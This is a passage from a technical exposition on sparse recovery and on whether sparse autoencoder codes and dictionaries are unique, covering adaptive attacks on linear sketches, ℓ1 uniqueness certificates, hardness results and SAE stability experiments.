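Dependence can also arise when someone uses the same matrix repeatedly. *Sublinear Time, Measurement-Optimal, Sparse Recovery For All* (2010) considers two signals measured by one matrix, where the second depends on what the recovery of the first revealed. A "for all" guarantee still covers the second signal, but with a "for each" guarantee, an opponent may learn enough about the matrix to choose a second signal that the matrix maps to zero. A similar loop can occur in interpretability research when a researcher looks at the features an SAE reports, edits the text and runs the SAE again.

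*How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?* (Hardt and Woodruff, 2012) studies the *linear sketch*, a short vector Ax from which an algorithm estimates some property of a long vector x. The paper gives a less hostile example, in which a grocery store estimates its best-selling items from Ax and changes its stock in response, which affects the next x.

A sketch with a single row shows how an opponent can use the estimates to learn about the sketch's randomness. Woodruff and Zhou (2026), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, recall a classical method that draws a vector s of N random signs and estimates the squared length of x as ⟨s, x⟩². This estimate is correct on average for any x fixed in advance. Suppose an opponent who cannot see s starts with a 1 in the first position of x and zeros elsewhere, which gives an estimate of 1. Putting another 1 in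 the second position raises the estimate to 4 if the two signs agree and lowers it to 0 if they don't. The opponent goes through all positions and keeps only the ones that raise the estimate. With N = 4096, about 2,048 positions remain, all with the same sign. The true squared length is then about 2,048, but the estimate is about 2,048², which is too large by a factor of about 2,048. Practical sketches average over several rows, and Woodruff and Zhou outline a similar attack on them.

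Hardt and Woodruff prove that every linear sketch has this weakness. In their model, one party draws A once and uses it throughout. The other submits vectors one at a time, sees only the answers, and can choose each vector based on the earlier answers. The sketch only has to tell whether the length of x is at most 1 or at least B, for some B ≥ 2, and the algorithm that interprets Ax may have unlimited computing power. If A has fewer than N − O(log(NB)) rows, an efficient attack can still find inputs on which the sketch often answers wrongly, using a number of queries polynomial in d and B.

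The attacker first queries the sketch with random Gaussian vectors. The sketch Ax depends only on the part of x that lies in the row span of A. When this part is longer than usual, the output is more likely to be "long", so vectors with this output lie slightly closer to the row span on average. The attacker collects many of them and computes the direction in which they vary most, which lies almost entirely in the row span. The attacker then makes all later queries nearly perpendicular to that direction and repeats the process for at most d rounds. By then the attacker knows almost the whole row span and can submit long vectors that A maps nearly to zero.

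A "for each" guarantee doesn't prevent this because it covers only inputs chosen independently of A. The first query meets that condition, but the second depends on the first answer, which depends on A.

For approximately sparse vectors, instance optimality in ℓ2 means that the recovery error is at most C times the length of the tail. Hardt and Woodruff show that with far fewer than N/C² rows, an attacker who sees only the outputs can find an input that violates this bound, even for k = 1. The uniform guarantee also needs N/C² rows, so letting the input depend on earlier outputs removes nearly all the reduction in rows that fixing it in advance allows.

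Their theorem doesn't apply to exactly sparse codes, where choosing inputs based on earlier outputs can be harmless. When ℓ1 minimization recovers x, it returns only what the person who chose x already knew. As long as every input is exactly k-sparse and every recovery succeeds, the outputs therefore give no information about A, and the inputs could all have been fixed in advance. If each fixed code fails with probability at most ε, the probability of any failure in t rounds is then at most tε. Activation vectors don't meet the sparsity condition because SAEs leave part of them unexplained, and the output then depends on how A interacts with that part.

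Later work has restored many of the guarantees lost under adaptive inputs, mostly for streaming algorithms, which update a small summary as data arrive. According to *Breaking the Quadratic Barrier* (2025), a general method of Hassidim and co-authors answers t adaptive queries by keeping about √t independent copies of a sketch and combining their answers. Woodruff and Zhou report that if the data only grow, robust algorithms need little more memory than ordinary ones. One reason is that a growing quantity can double only a few times, so a rounded answer seldom changes and reveals little.

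Many researchers expected robustness to require memory proportional to N when deletions are also allowed. *Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (2026) refuted this with an algorithm that combines several linear sketches to estimate squared length accurately, in memory that grows only as a power of log N. Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026) extended the result to other quantities, including the number of nonzero entries, in *Adversarial Robustness for Small Frequency Moments and a Weak Equivalence Theorem*. Hardt and Woodruff's theorem still holds, because the new algorithms add fresh randomness as they run and are not themselves linear sketches. A published SAE decoder is one fixed matrix, so fresh randomness cannot be added to it in this way.

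People who choose inputs for an SAE can usually also inspect its decoder. Woodruff and Zhou call an adversary with full access to the algorithm's internal state *white-box*. Sparse recovery can still be safe against such an adversary if their computing power is limited. The method uses a random matrix of integers modulo a number q. It relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can find a short nonzero integer vector that the matrix maps to zero modulo q. If two sparse integer codes with small entries had the same measurements, their difference would be such a vector. Ambiguous codes may therefore exist, but nobody can find them in reasonable time. A trained decoder doesn't have this protection, which comes from the design of the matrix.

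*L2/L2-foreach sparse recovery with low risk* (2013) considers an opponent with at most s bits of information about the matrix A and shows that of the order of k log(N/k) + s/α rows are enough to restore the ℓ2 guarantee with probability 1 − α. The union bound gives a simpler version for exact codes. If someone chooses the code from an s-bit summary of A, only 2ˢ codes are possible, each fixed before the draw, so the failure probability is at most 2ˢε. For a Gaussian dictionary of the common size, with ε = 10⁻²⁹, this bound stays below 1 percent for up to 89 bits. Two dictionary entries stored in double precision exceed that limit, since they take up 128 bits.

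## What can be checked for one given vector and dictionary

For a given A and y, a computation can sometimes replace a probabilistic guarantee. A *certificate* is a computed object that proves a property of one given code and dictionary, such as the dual vector h from the first section. Given A, x and h, one can confirm that x is the only ℓ1 minimizer for y = Ax with 4,096 inner products and a rank computation. This check works whether A is Gaussian or trained, and even if x depends on A. Such a certificate for ℓ1 uniqueness is easy to find at realistic sizes. Proving that a code is the only *sparsest* one is far harder, and no general method is practical at the common size.

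### Certifying the ℓ1 solution

The procedure uses the condition that Fuchs published in 2004.

1. Find a code x for y with the smallest sum of absolute values. This is a linear program once each coefficient is written as a positive part minus a negative part.
2. Let S be the support of x, and check that the atoms in S are linearly independent.
3. Find the h that has inner product sign(xᵢ) with every atom in S and keeps its largest absolute inner product with the other atoms, t, as small as possible. This is a linear program too.

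The code is the unique minimizer exactly when the atoms pass step 2 and the smallest t is below 1. If an SAE has already supplied x, step 1 is unnecessary, because the other two steps also prove that x is a minimizer for Ax.

At the common size, step 1 has 768 equations and 8,192 non-negative unknowns, and step 3 has 769 unknowns and about 8,100 inequalities. A standard solver should solve either in seconds or minutes. The least-squares candidate for h is even faster to compute, since it only requires solving a 40 × 40 system of equations.

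Most solvers return a dual vector along with the solution to step 1, but this vector may not show whether the solution is unique. The simplex method returns a corner of the region where all inner products lie between −1 and 1. In 768 dimensions, at least 768 of these limits hold with equality at a corner. Only 40 atoms are active, so at least 728 inactive atoms have an inner product of exactly 1 or −1. Such a vector proves that no code has a smaller sum than x, but not that x is the only code with that sum, so step 3 searches again.

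Rounding matters only when t is very close to 1. At t = 0.9, for example, adding a tiny combination of the active atoms to h corrects rounding errors in the sign equations and barely changes the other inner products. In doubtful cases one can use exact fractions, since every number stored in a decoder is a fraction.

The size of t also measures how costly the alternatives are. For any other code z for y, the proof in the first section, with t as the limit on the inner products outside S, gives

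‖z‖₁ ≥ ‖x‖₁ + (1 − t)·(sum of |zⱼ| outside S),

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. With t = 0.5, a code that puts a total weight of 10 on other atoms has a sum at least 5 larger than that of x.

For non-negative codes, step 3 limits the inner products outside S only from above, as in the first section. *Equivalence and Strong Equivalence between Sparsest and Least ℓ1-Norm Nonnegative Solutions* (Zhao, 2012) proves that this test is also exact. An SAE code that passes the signed test also passes this one.

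### Certifying a whole support

One h covers all values with a given support and signs. Joel Tropp's *exact recovery condition*, also from 2004, covers every sign pattern on the support at once. It uses the vectors w_j = A_S⁺a_j, the least-squares coefficients of the outside atoms, and requires

‖w_j‖₁ < 1 for every atom a_j outside S,

with the atoms in S independent. The section on fixed dictionaries derived this as the condition for the least-squares h to work with all signs.

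Orthogonal matching pursuit also recovers every code on such a support. As long as it has picked only atoms in S, its residual r lies in the span of S, so for j outside S, ⟨a_j, r⟩ is a weighted sum of the inner products of r with the atoms in S, with the entries of w_j as weights. If ‖w_j‖₁ < 1 for every such j, then |⟨a_j, r⟩| is smaller than the largest absolute inner product of r with an atom in S, and the next pick is correct too. If ‖w_j‖₁ > 1 for some j, then some code on S gives a signal whose inner products with the atoms in S equal the signs of the entries of w_j, and the method picks a wrong atom first.

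The check uses one factorization of A_S, reused for all 4,056 atoms outside the support, and no linear program. It takes well under a second on an ordinary computer. But in a Gaussian dictionary of the common size, it typically succeeds only for supports of up to about twenty atoms.

ℓ1 minimization can still succeed when the condition fails. The exact requirement is the condition on vectors u with Au = 0 from the section on spark and coherence, which *Smoothed analysis in compressed sensing* (2025) calls the null space property relative to S. Checking it directly means looking for a separate h for each sign pattern. At k = 40 this takes 2³⁹, or about 5.5 × 10¹¹, linear programs, since opposite patterns have the same answer. There is little reason to do this for SAE codes, because their nonzero entries are always positive and a single h covers all the values.

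### A certified solution that is not the sparsest

None of these certificates proves that a code is the sparsest. The first section had a case of this in the four-atom dictionary. A five-atom dictionary in three dimensions shows where the sparser code can hide. Let **1** = (1, 1, 1) and u = (1, −1, 0)/√2, which has length one and is perpendicular to **1**. The atoms are the coordinate directions e₁, e₂, e₃ and

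a₄ = (u + 0.1·**1**)/√1.03, a₅ = (u − 0.1·**1**)/√1.03.

The divisor makes them unit vectors, because u and 0.1·**1** are perpendicular and have squared lengths 1 and 0.03.

The vector y = **1** has the code e₁ + e₂ + e₃, with sum 3. Its three atoms are independent, and the sign equations force h = **1**. The inner products of h with a₄ and a₅ are 0.3/√1.03 ≈ 0.296 and −0.296, so t ≈ 0.296 and the code is the unique ℓ1 minimizer. However, u cancels in the difference a₄ − a₅, which leaves 0.2·**1**/√1.03. Therefore

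y = 5√1.03·a₄ − 5√1.03·a₅,

a code with only two atoms and a sum of 10√1.03 ≈ 10.15.

No single atom is parallel to y, and no pair of coordinate directions can produce it. A coordinate direction combined with a₄ or a₅ could produce y only if that atom had two equal coordinates, and neither does. The code on a₄ and a₅ is therefore the unique sparsest one, and it shares no atom with the certified ℓ1 solution.

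The two atoms have an inner product of 0.94, and their contributions nearly cancel. Requiring non-negative coefficients doesn't exclude such codes, because replacing a₅ by −a₅ makes both coefficients positive. The certificate does limit them, because by the inequality above, a code that uses none of the atoms in S must have a sum of at least ‖x‖₁/t. This bound is 10.15 here, which is exactly the sum of the two-atom code.

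The exact recovery condition on one support also doesn't exclude a sparser code on another. In four dimensions, take e₁, e₂, e₃ and the two atoms (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, ±1)/√1.03. For the support {e₁, e₂, e₃}, both outside atoms have ‖w_j‖₁ ≈ 0.296, so ℓ1 minimization and orthogonal matching pursuit recover every code on that support. One of these codes writes the vector (1, 1, 1, 0) as e₁ + e₂ + e₃, which uses three atoms, but the same vector is 5√1.03 times the sum of the other two.

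### Proving that a code is the sparsest

If the spark of the dictionary A exceeds 2k, every k-sparse code is the unique sparsest code for its vector. Coherence gives a lower bound on the spark, and linear programming can give a better one. For each atom i, a linear program maximizes uᵢ over all u with Au = 0 and ‖u‖₁ ≤ 1. Let β be the largest of the N results. Each entry of a vector that A maps to zero is then at most β times the vector's ℓ1 norm in absolute value. A vector with s nonzero entries has at least one entry that makes up 1/s or more of its ℓ1 norm, so the spark is at least 1/β. Any k entries make up at most kβ of the norm, so k < 1/(2β) also guarantees ℓ1 recovery. Tang and Nehorai (2011), in *Verifiable and Computable Performance Analysis of Sparsity Recovery*, solve these N programs directly and report that this is orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods.

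They also quote the result that when N is at least 32d, the test cannot certify any k above √(2d). With 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, N/d is only 5.3, so that result doesn't apply, but the argument against instance optimality gives a limit here too. When the coordinate directions are projected onto the space of vectors that A maps to zero, at least one projection has squared length 0.8125 or more. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its largest entry makes up at least 1/31.7 of the sum of the absolute values of its entries. So β is at least 1/31.7 for every dictionary of this size, and the test can never certify more than k = 15. The Welch bound sets the same limit for coherence. For a typical Gaussian dictionary, where coherence certifies k = 3, a large-dimension estimate suggests that the linear programs would certify k = 7 or 8, which is better but still well below 40.

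Exhaustive search does not require the spark. It checks by least squares whether each set of 40 atoms can produce y. At a trillion sets per second, checking all 3 × 10⁹⁶ sets would take about 10⁷⁷ years. The dictionary with 50 atoms in the previous section has 3.7 × 10¹⁰ sets of eleven atoms, which is few enough to check.

*Mixed-integer optimization* tries to test uniqueness without visiting every support. Each atom gets a switch bᵢ that is 0 or 1, with the constraint |xᵢ| ≤ M·bᵢ for some cap M on the coefficients. The solver looks for a code for y with at most k switches on, of which at most k − 1 belong to S. It splits the problem by fixing switches and discards a branch if a relaxation, in which switches may take fractional values, has no solution. If it discards every branch, no such code exists with coefficients of magnitude at most M. The search is not guaranteed to finish in reasonable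 time.

The solver's result covers only codes whose coefficients are within the cap M. In the three-dimensional example, the sparser code has coefficients of about 5.07, so a solver with M = 5 would exclude it and return three as the minimum number of atoms for y.

A tight cap also makes the ℓ1 certificate more useful. A competitor whose coefficients are all at most M in absolute value needs at least ‖x‖₁/M nonzero entries. Suppose that all forty values of a certified code equal 1 and that we have reason to exclude coefficients above 1. Every other code for y has an ℓ1 norm above 40, so it needs at least 41 atoms, and x is the unique sparsest code within the cap. With M = 5, the same argument excludes only codes with eight atoms or fewer. Real SAE codes have unequal values, so a cap that admits the largest one also fails to rule out some sparser codes.

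### Hardness results

*The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property* (Tillmann and Pfetsch, 2012) proves that computing the spark is NP-hard. The proof turns a graph into a matrix with one column per edge. For m > 4, the graph contains m vertices that are all connected to each other exactly when some set of m(m − 1)/2 or fewer columns is linearly dependent. A fast method for computing the spark would therefore give a fast way to find out whether such vertices exist, and with it a fast way to solve every problem in NP.

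It follows that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can decide for every matrix A and every k whether the restricted isometry constant δ_k is below 1. The same is true of deciding whether, in every nonzero vector that A maps to zero, the absolute values of any k entries sum to less than the total over all entries. Confirming that a dictionary is in general position is also hard in this sense. Several results in the earlier sections rely on general position, which remains an assumption for a trained decoder unless someone can prove it.

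Tillmann and Pfetsch point out limits to these theorems. They concern the worst matrices, and for a fixed k the running time grows only as a power of N, although at k = 40 that power is too large to be practical. ℓ1 recovery requires that no k positions hold *half* of the sum, and the proof leaves open how hard this condition is to check. The restricted isometry result has a similar gap. *Certifying the restricted isometry property is hard* (2012) gives an independent proof, in which the constant δ in the hard cases is 1 − 2^(−5dNp), where p is roughly the number of bits in the largest entry. At the common size, this δ differs from 1 only after more than 15 million binary digits, whereas the recovery theorems need a δ of about 0.6 or less.

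*The Average-Case Time Complexity of Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property* (2020) gives evidence that the property is hard to certify even for random matrices. A certifier must never approve a matrix without the property but must approve most Gaussian ones. Ding, Kunisky and colleagues alter Gaussian matrices by picking a sparse vector and removing most of each row's component along it, so that the matrix shrinks this vector far too much. A certifier would have to tell the altered matrices from the unaltered ones. Algorithms based on low-degree polynomials in the entries, which match the best known algorithms on many such problems, need time of about N^(s²/d) to do this for sparsity s, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. An algorithm by Koiran and Zouzias achieves that running time. Extending the lower bound to all algorithms relies on a conjecture.

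At s = 80, the exponent s²/d is 8.3, which would mean about 10³⁰ operations. The hidden logarithms could change this greatly, since a single factor of ln 4096 would raise the exponent to 69, making the method hardly faster than trying all sets of 80 atoms. The result concerns near-dependencies, so it doesn't rule out a faster way to prove that no exact dependency exists, which is all that exact uniqueness requires.

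### Searching for a second code

A second code, like a dependent set of atoms, is hard to find but easy to verify. If any method finds a z ≠ x with at most k nonzero entries, computing Az and checking that it equals Ax is enough to refute sparsest-code uniqueness. It is therefore worth running several solvers on the same vector, such as ℓ1 minimization with different weights on the atoms, greedy methods, and local searches from random starting points.

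If the solvers all return x, uniqueness remains unproven. Solvers tend to return codes without large cancelling coefficients, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. In the four-dimensional example, ℓ1 minimization and orthogonal matching pursuit both return the three-atom code and miss the one with two atoms. Zhao gives a dictionary of six atoms in three dimensions for which one vector has three sparsest non-negative codes. Each uses two atoms, and their coefficients sum to 1/3, 3/5 and 5 respectively. ℓ1 minimization always returns the first, and its certificate is valid.

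A failed search for a second code is stronger evidence that none exists if the same search has succeeded where a second code was known to exist. One can build such a test by copying the decoder, replacing one atom with a combination of 79 others, and splitting the resulting dependency into two 40-sparse codes for the same vector. If the solvers start from one code and rarely find the other, their failure to find a second code for the original decoder is only weak evidence. If they usually find it, that failure is evidence against second codes of this kind, but other kinds may be harder to find.

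The search can be exhaustive for exchanges of one or two atoms. There are 162,240 ways to exchange one of the forty active atoms for an inactive one, and about 6.4 × 10⁹ ways to exchange two. A computer can test all of these by least squares. If none reproduces y, every competing 40-sparse code differs from x in at least three atoms. There are already about 10¹⁴ ways to exchange three.

### When the reconstruction is only approximate

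For an SAE, these tests apply exactly to the vector Ax, the decoder's output minus its offset. For the activation y itself, another code only has to reconstruct y to within some error ε, so x can no longer be strictly unique. If the error of x is below ε, small changes to its values also fit. Even if ε is the SAE's own error, there is usually a better code on the same support, because the encoder does not choose the values by least squares. The support can still be unique, as can the values up to some margin.

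Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, note that sparse representations are unstable under noise in general, and prove stability for sufficiently sparse codes over favourable dictionaries. For one given code, the certificate h provides a bound that depends on neither a random model nor the coherence. Suppose that x and z both reconstruct y to within ε and that ‖z‖₁ ≤ ‖x‖₁. Then Az and Ax differ by at most 2ε, and the earlier inequality becomes

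sum of |zⱼ| outside S ≤ 2ε‖h‖/(1 − t).

With forty perpendicular active atoms of value 1, h has length at least √40 ≈ 6.3. Suppose that an h of this length achieves t = 0.5. If x leaves 0.1 percent of the squared length of y unexplained, a competitor can place a weight of at most about 5 on other atoms, out of a total of 40. If x leaves 10 percent unexplained, the bound is 53, which is more than the total, so the certificate no longer excludes even a code that shares no atoms with x.

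Tang and Nehorai compute a bound on the error in each coefficient that holds for all k-sparse codes under a given dictionary. If the bound is below half the code's smallest nonzero magnitude, setting the small coefficients of the ℓ1 solution to zero gives the correct support. But the method works only where their linear programs certify exact recovery, so it cannot go beyond k = 15 for any dictionary of the common size.

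Uniqueness is again a well-defined question for the lasso, which puts a weight λ on the sum of absolute values. Zhang and colleagues prove that a lasso solution is unique under the same condition as before, with independent active atoms and a strict h. The residual divided by λ is the obvious candidate for h, but it may not be strict even when the solution is unique. In their example, the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 2) and (2, −2), not scaled to length one, with y = (1, 1) and λ = 1. The only solution is (0, 1/4, 0). The residual (1, 1/2) has inner product 1 with all three atoms, so it is not strict and cannot establish uniqueness. The vector h = (1/2, 1/2) has inner products 1/2, 1 and 0, which proves that the solution is unique.

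All lasso solutions for a given λ have the same reconstruction, as Zhang and colleagues also show. The certificate therefore rules out other minimizing codes for that one reconstruction. A different λ generally gives a different reconstruction, possibly with a different support, and each may have its own valid certificate. Proving that the sparsest code within the tolerance is unique remains as hard as before, since finding such a code is NP-hard with or without noise.

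## When the dictionary is learned from the activations

A code is unique only relative to a dictionary. Two researchers who train SAEs on the same network with different random seeds get different decoders, and each may find a valid certificate that their code for the same activation vector is unique. To call either code *the* decomposition, they would also have to know that the activations determine the dictionary. Several theorems show that activations can do so, given enough data and enough different combinations of atoms.

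Reordering the atoms along with their coefficients, or multiplying an atom by a nonzero constant and dividing its coefficients by the same constant, doesn't change any reconstructed vector. A dictionary therefore counts as unique if the data determine it up to the order, sign and length of its atoms.

### From subspaces to atoms

If every activation vector combined the same two atoms, a₁ and a₂, the vectors would fill a plane, and any two non-parallel vectors in that plane would serve equally well as atoms. If other activation vectors combine a₁ with a₃, they fill a second plane. The two planes meet in the line through a₁, so the data determine a₁ up to sign and length.

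The proofs of the uniqueness theorems extend this idea by identifying the subspace spanned by each support's atoms, then intersecting these subspaces to find the individual atoms. This works when the spark exceeds 2k, because the spans of two supports of size k then intersect only in the span of their shared atoms.

Identifying the subspaces takes most of the data, because a competing dictionary B may use many different supports to represent the vectors from one support of A. Let M be the number of supports of size k. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, take kM codes on each support, chosen so that any k of them are linearly independent. Since B has only M supports of size k, at least k of the resulting vectors must share a support in B. Those k vectors span the subspace of the support in A, so it coincides with the subspace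 of the shared support in B. A combinatorial lemma then shows that B has the same atoms as A.

This theorem involves no probability. One set of kM² codes works for every dictionary with spark above 2k, and B only needs to have N atoms and give every vector a k-sparse code.

Drawing the codes at random reduces the number of vectors needed. If A is fixed first and k + 1 random codes are then drawn on each support, then with probability one, any k + 1 of the resulting vectors are linearly independent unless they all come from the same support. A support of B can therefore hold at most k + 1 of them. There are (k + 1)M vectors for M supports, so each support of B must hold exactly the k + 1 vectors from one support of A. If the codes are chosen before A, Hillar and Sommer prove only that almost every dictionary works, and the exceptions may depend on the codes.

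A 2006 theorem by Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein already needed only (k + 1)M vectors and did not rely on probability. According to Hillar and Sommer, it assumed more about the competitor B. B must also have a spark above 2k, and its codes, like the original ones, must use every support at least k + 1 times, with values in general position. The 2006 theorem therefore does not exclude a competitor that uses only some of its supports.

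Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, reduce the number of supports that must occur. They need a family of supports in which every atom belongs to the same number of supports, r, and is the only atom that those r supports share. For k = 40, one can arrange the 4,096 atoms in a circle and use the 4,096 blocks of 40 neighbours, which gives r = 40. For k = 64, one can arrange the atoms in a 64 × 64 square and use only the 64 rows and 64 columns, because each atom lies where one row crosses one column.

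| Theorem | Supports that must occur | Vectors needed | At N = 4096, k = 40 | Role of probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein | all M | (k + 1)M | 1.3 × 10⁹⁸ | none |
| Hillar and Sommer, chosen codes | all M | kM² | 4 × 10¹⁹⁴ | none |
| Hillar and Sommer, random values | all M | (k + 1)M | 1.3 × 10⁹⁸ | values drawn after A is fixed |
| Garfinkle and Hillar, circular blocks | 4,096 | N(k − 1)M + N | 5 × 10¹⁰¹ | none |

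Garfinkle and Hillar also weaken the condition on the dictionary. The matrix A must not map any nonzero code to zero if the code's support lies in the union of two supports from the family. In their example, the atoms are e₁, …, e₅ and e₁ + e₃ + e₅ (not scaled to length one), and the supports are the six pairs of neighbours on a circle. The spark is 4, which is too small for k = 2, but the dependent set {1, 3, 5, 6} is not a union of two such pairs, so the data still determine all six atoms. For the circular blocks at the common size, a computer could check all of the roughly 8.4 million unions of two supports, whereas checking the full spark condition is impossible.

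The theorem also covers noise and extra atoms. If B reconstructs every vector to within a small enough ε, its atoms differ from the original ones by at most a constant times ε. If B has one extra atom, the theorem still guarantees recovery of all but r − 1 of the original atoms, which is 4,057 out of 4,096 for the circular blocks.

No data set comes close to the numbers in the table. The SAEs on Pythia-160M discussed below were each trained on 512 million activation vectors. With M = 4,096 atoms, that exceeds (k + 1)·C(M, k) only for k up to 2. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary. A unit-length atom in 768 dimensions has 767 degrees of freedom, and requiring a vector to lie in the span of forty given atoms imposes 728 conditions on those atoms. About 4,300 vectors could therefore be enough to prevent the atoms from moving continuously, although a quite different dictionary might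 still fit the same vectors. The theorems require many more vectors because they exclude every possible assignment of vectors to supports.

### Competitors of other sizes

Most of these results fix the competitor's number of atoms and sparsity in advance, but nobody knows how many features a language model has. The main uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues lets both numbers vary. It keeps their assumptions from the first section that the codes are exact, non-negative and k-sparse, and that the dictionary A shrinks no 2k-sparse code by more than a fixed factor (the lower half of the restricted isometry property). It also assumes that the codes are *rich*, meaning that on each support of size k, the values that occur do not all lie in finitely many lower-dimensional subspaces.

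A competitor consists of a dictionary B with N′ atoms and non-negative k′-sparse codes that reproduce every activation vector exactly. B must satisfy the same condition on shrinking. Peng and colleagues call the competitor *efficient* if at least one of these holds:

- N′ = N and k′ = k;
- k′ < k, whatever the number of atoms;
- N′ < N and k′ < 2k.

By the theorem, every efficient competitor equals the original dictionary and codes, up to the order of the atoms. So no exact dictionary of this kind can make the codes shorter, and one with fewer atoms in total must sometimes use at least twice as many per vector.

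Richness replaces the huge sample sizes of the earlier theorems. The competing dictionary B has finitely many supports, and each can represent only the part of a subspace of A that lies in its span. If every part were smaller than the whole subspace, finitely many smaller subspaces would contain all the values, contradicting richness. So some support of B spans the whole subspace, which requires at least k atoms. A longer argument rules out smaller dictionaries by using Hall's theorem on matchings in graphs to assign a different atom of B to each atom of A.

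All of these assumptions are uniform, and none involves probability. The lower bound on shrinking covers every 2k-sparse code, richness covers all 3 × 10⁹⁶ supports at the common size, and the equation y = Ax holds for every input. Real activations may violate each of them. Some features exclude each other, so supports that contain both never occur. Even on supports that do occur, a finite data set is never rich for k ≥ 2, because finitely many vectors lie on finitely many lines. Even the activations from every possible input would not be rich, since a finite vocabulary and a limited context length allow only finitely many inputs. Richness is therefore an idealization, like treating a very fine grid as a continuum.

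The violation that matters most in practice is one feature implying another. Suppose that atom j, for the word "short", is active only when atom i, for "starts with S", is active too. For every λ ≥ 0,

xᵢaᵢ + xⱼaⱼ = (xᵢ + λxⱼ)aᵢ + xⱼ(aⱼ − λaᵢ).

The right side uses a different second atom (rescaled to length one), but the same two features are active and the coefficients are still non-negative. No amount of such data can determine λ. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a weaker theorem for such hierarchies, which guarantees that an SAE can recover when each feature is active but not its direction.

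### Features that recur in larger SAEs

To make the theory testable, Peng and colleagues consider dictionaries with fewer atoms than the network has features. Under their "recovery principle", if such a dictionary's average squared error is within a constant factor of the best possible, it contains a close match for every sufficiently frequent feature. A feature is frequent enough if its frequency exceeds a constant times the total frequency of all features outside the n most frequent, where n is the number of atoms in the dictionary. SAEs of different sizes should therefore share many frequent features.

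They ran 90 million texts through two embedding models, which turn each text into a single vector, and trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 atoms on the resulting vectors. They paired the atoms of each SAE one-to-one with those of every larger SAE and counted a pair as a match when its cosine, the inner product of the two unit vectors, was at least 0.7. In the SAEs with 4,096 atoms, 72.6 percent of the atoms had a match in all five larger SAEs for Google's gemini-embedding-2, and 69.4 percent for llama-embed-nemotron-8b. When they compared activations instead of directions, the shares were 59.7 percent for gemini-embedding-2 and 66.4 percent for llama-embed-nemotron-8b.

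Chance can't explain matches like these, because two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. But structure in the data could explain some of them even without atomic features. A related experiment partly controls for this by comparing SAEs trained on different collections of text. Between 26 and 59 percent of their atoms matched, compared with at most 15 percent of principal components, which are the directions of greatest variance.

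The 70 percent figure overstates the evidence for a unique dictionary. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so two atoms that both match a third may be perpendicular, and the matches in the five larger SAEs need not be the same feature. The 4,096 atoms are also hardly overcomplete, since the two models have 3,072 and 4,096 dimensions. The theory doesn't predict the 70 percent figure, because the constant in the recovery principle is unknown. For example, if the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls like 1/i², the principle guarantees a number of atoms of order √4096 = 64. Finally, the experiment compares directions and average activations, so it doesn't test whether any single vector has a unique code.

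### Different random seeds

Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested stability more directly in 2025 by training SAEs that differed only in the random seed. SAEs with 131,072 atoms, trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30 percent of their features across seeds. SAEs with a penalty on the sum of the entries were more stable than TopK SAEs.

The 30 percent and the 70 percent are compatible because Paulo and Belrose compared all the features of two very wide SAEs, including many rare features, whereas Peng and colleagues looked for the features of a small SAE in larger ones. Peng and colleagues also find that common features are more likely to persist, as their theory predicts. But anyone who uses a wide SAE to decompose one vector relies on its rare features too.

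Even if the data determine the dictionary, training may not find it. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies SAEs whose encoder is the transpose of the decoder. It gives conditions under which the true dictionary minimizes the reconstruction error but the encoder still returns wrong codes. For example, with three atoms at 120 degrees to each other in a plane, the encoder turns the code (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) into (0.3, 0, 0). The paper proves that the minimizer is unique and recovers the codes only in the limit where almost every input has at most one active feature. That theorem also requires that no two atoms have a positive inner product. At most 2d nonzero vectors in d dimensions can satisfy this. At the common size of d = 768, the maximum is 1,536, so no dictionary with 4,096 atoms qualifies.

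A different training method might help. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) adjust each encoder offset during training so that its feature fires at a suitable rate. They prove that a simplified version of the method recovers all the features when the data come from their statistical model, which real activations may not follow. On a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, they report more consistent features across runs than with TopK.

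### The same dictionary with different codes

Two SAEs could also agree on the dictionary and still disagree on the codes. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove this with a dictionary built for the purpose. For k = 40, its first forty atoms are the coordinate directions e₁, …, e₄₀, and the next two are

(e₃₉ + κe₄₀)/√(1 + κ²) and (κe₃₉ + e₄₀)/√(1 + κ²),

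with κ between 0 and 1. All remaining atoms lie in the span of the first forty.

Atoms 41 and 42 span the same plane as atoms 39 and 40, so any reconstruction can be written using atoms 1 to 40 or using atoms 1 to 38, 41 and 42. Given any continuous encoder for this dictionary, one can use either set of atoms to build a second continuous encoder with exactly the same reconstructions. If an input's reconstruction has a nonzero component in the plane, one can choose the second encoder so that its code for that input has a different support from the first encoder's.

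The theorem refutes the inference from a stable dictionary to stable codes, but it has little bearing on trained SAEs. It proves only that there is one dictionary that is bad for all encoders. That dictionary has a spark of at most 3, and its 4,096 atoms all lie in a 40-dimensional subspace, so it can't reconstruct activations that vary in more than 40 directions. For a dictionary with a spark above 80, the spark theorem gives the opposite result, at least for exact codes.

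### Restricted isometry on observed supports

To guarantee stable codes for a trained SAE, Nelson and colleagues use a weaker form of the restricted isometry property, which they call the *approximate* restricted isometry property. It has to hold only on the union of any two supports that the encoder produces. Even 512 million activation vectors give at most about 10¹⁷ such unions, compared with 6 × 10¹⁶⁹ possible sets of 80 atoms. The subtraction argument then works for any two codes with observed supports, but it doesn't rule out a competing code on a support the encoder never uses.

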